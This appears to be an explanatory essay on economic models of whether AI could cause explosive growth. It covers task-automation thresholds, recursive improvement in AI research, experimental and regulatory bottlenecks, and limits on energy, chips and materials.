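Automation has long been under way without speeding up growth. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. The count is rough, because they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each year. Even so, it suggests that automation was needed just to keep growth steady, so AI would have to automate tasks faster than earlier machines did to speed up growth.

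Given the other values in their model, growth eventually explodes if the share of tasks left to people starts out shrinking by more than about 1.75 percent a year and keeps falling towards zero. That share has been shrinking by 1.7 percent a year in private business, just below the threshold, and by 4 percent a year in the computer industry, far above it.

Being near the line does not bring fast growth soon. If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. But if even 3 percent of tasks always need a person, income never becomes infinite, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a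 year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

The slower case, in which the economy is just short of the line, also depends on population growth. Its growth rate rises very slowly towards 19 percent a year, but only because Jones and Tonetti assume that population grows by 1 percent a year forever. With a constant population, their formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero.

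In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that the fastest scenario in a later version of the paper reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, but predicts at least 30 percent, expecting machines to take over tasks sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey also attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links.

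The historical record can't settle whether machines can take the place of people in the loop. Earlier machines replaced people in one kind of task at a time, so each new task needed a new invention. AI that learns as flexibly as a person might pick up the last tasks as easily as the first, and the pace of automation since 1950 would then be a poor guide. But Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and comforting a confused patient at night. Cheaper computing alone does little to automate either. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

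Davidson accepted that a few tasks that are hard to automate could prevent explosive growth, but he saw a more than one-third chance that robots able to do every job would cause it. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century were about even.

### Faster AI research

AI could speed up AI research well before it speeds up the economy, because researchers do most of that work on computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code inside AI companies, and predicts that it will take over most of their research and development within a few years.

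Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on a condition much like the one for the whole economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add up two effects of better algorithms on the discovery of further ones:

direct effect + (effect on AI's abilities × effect of those abilities on research) > 1

Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder. Suppose that, through this effect alone, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the yearly flow of new improvements by 0.3 percent. If the resulting more capable AI raises that flow by more than another 0.7 percent, the total exceeds 1 percent and progress accelerates even without more researchers or chips.

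To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They estimate that for AI progress to feed on itself, each additional point must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the actual gain has been around 9 percent. Over ten points, that compounds to make research about 2.4 times as productive, when it would need to be four times as productive. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they also find that the gain per point has been rising. The calculation is reasonable evidence that AI progress was not yet feeding on itself in September 2026, but weak evidence about 2027.

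*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that most such models treat research as a single quantity that AI produces more or less efficiently. This overlooks the difference between doing familiar research work more efficiently and doing kinds of work that previously needed a person. The paper therefore bases its condition for an explosion on how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, which companies can observe now, whereas earlier models assumed that AI already did all of them.

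Algorithms have been improving quickly even without a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But this progress has depended on companies adding ever more computing power. If shortages of electricity or money slow that growth, AI may have to become a much better researcher just to keep algorithms improving at the same pace.

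### Experiments and other delays

Research has weak links too. Suppose a ten-month project consists of six months of reading, coding and analysis and four months of running experiments. AI that did the first part instantly would make the project two and a half times as fast. Further improvements in its reasoning could shorten the remaining four months only by reducing the number of experiments needed. Benjamin Jones (2025) models this for fields from cancer drugs to software design. In his model, the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

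AI research also has delays, though shorter ones than medicine. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that experiments and training runs take time and that few people now expect an explosion overnight, though it considers one over a period of months possible. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI companies use much of their computing power for experiments, so a shortage of chips could hold back even a very large number of AI researchers. Good training data and people with the judgement to choose promising questions might also run short.

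### From AI research to the whole economy

Better AI raises total output only if it also helps people make things other than AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. Progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

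That is surprisingly little automation outside software. The result holds despite bottlenecks only if machines keep taking over tasks fast enough, which Jones and Tonetti doubt. Estimates range from six years to no visible effect for decades, largely because of different assumptions about how quickly machines will take over the hard tasks. Nobody has yet measured that speed for AI.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check each result in minutes, without becoming much better at running a hospital or a building site. AI research could then accelerate for a while with little effect on GWP.

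National accounts show no explosive growth so far. American productivity growth has only returned to about its postwar average. In 2021, Davidson cited the lack of early signs in economic statistics as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would occur within about two decades. The history of computing is a reason not to rely too much on this test, since decades of collapsing computing costs barely affected national totals.

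### Regulation

Governments could also slow the loop by limiting the training of large models or by reserving certain jobs for people, for instance in courts and hospitals. Reserving a job for people creates a weak link even where machines could do the work. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains would be enormous and any country that held back would fear falling behind. They add that better algorithms and cheaper chips make AI easier to train each year, so enforcing limits on computing power would require ever more surveillance.

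Their historical example is England, which banned the export of certain machines and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers moved both abroad anyway, and the government had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The example is weaker than it looks because England wasn't restricting the technology's use at home. It wanted to use the technology as much as possible while keeping it from other countries. A licensing rule for doctors is also much easier to enforce than a ban on carrying blueprints across the Channel. Regulation probably can't hold back every country for a century, but it could delay the effects in many industries by years.

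### Energy, chips and materials

Some forecasts of rapid growth leave out limits on energy and raw materials. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, divide production into physical action and the instructions that guide it. Once AI supplies the instructions, people can copy them at almost no cost, so growth depends on how fast the economy can build computers and other machines. They expect growth to speed up about tenfold. Their equations treat energy and raw materials as free and unlimited, or at least too abundant ever to be a bottleneck.

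Energy is abundant compared with present use, but growth can use up even a huge surplus quickly. People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, while about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. The table shows how long energy use would take to reach various limits if it grew as fast as output.

| Limit | Increase over present use | At 3% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
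| 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 87-fold | 151 years | 17 years |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 8,700-fold | 307 years | 35 years |
| The same, with 100 times more output per unit of energy | 870,000-fold (output) | 463 years | 52 years |
| The sun's entire output | 19-trillion-fold | 1,035 years | 117 years |

The first limit matters even if the energy comes from nuclear power, because nearly all energy ends up as heat. Releasing an extra 1,740 terawatts at the Earth's surface would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels largely avoid this, since they use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land.

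These limits rule out infinite output but not explosive growth. At 30 percent a year, output would be 87 times as large after 17 years, and the world would have changed radically before energy ran short. Davidson similarly says that a growth model can be useful until growth reaches physical limits. He also notes that some biological populations grow by more than 30 percent a year, so growth at that speed is physically possible for a complex system.

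A more immediate limit is how fast AI chips can be made. 80,000 Hours estimates that production roughly doubles every year, and gives the example of 270 million AI workers becoming 540 million a year later. If that growth continued and each AI worker could do a person's job, the 270 million would grow to outnumber the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers within four years.

Power supply is growing much more slowly. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres' electricity use would grow by about 15 percent a year, roughly doubling to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. If their use doubled every year instead, within about six years they would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now. So chip production can keep doubling for long only if each chip needs far less power, or if power companies build much faster than planned.

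An economy growing by 30 percent a year would have to double its energy supply about every two years and eight months, unless it produced more with each unit of energy. It would also have to expand its mines, factories and power lines at a similar pace. Even data centres, which companies are building unusually fast, are on course to increase their electricity use at only half that rate.
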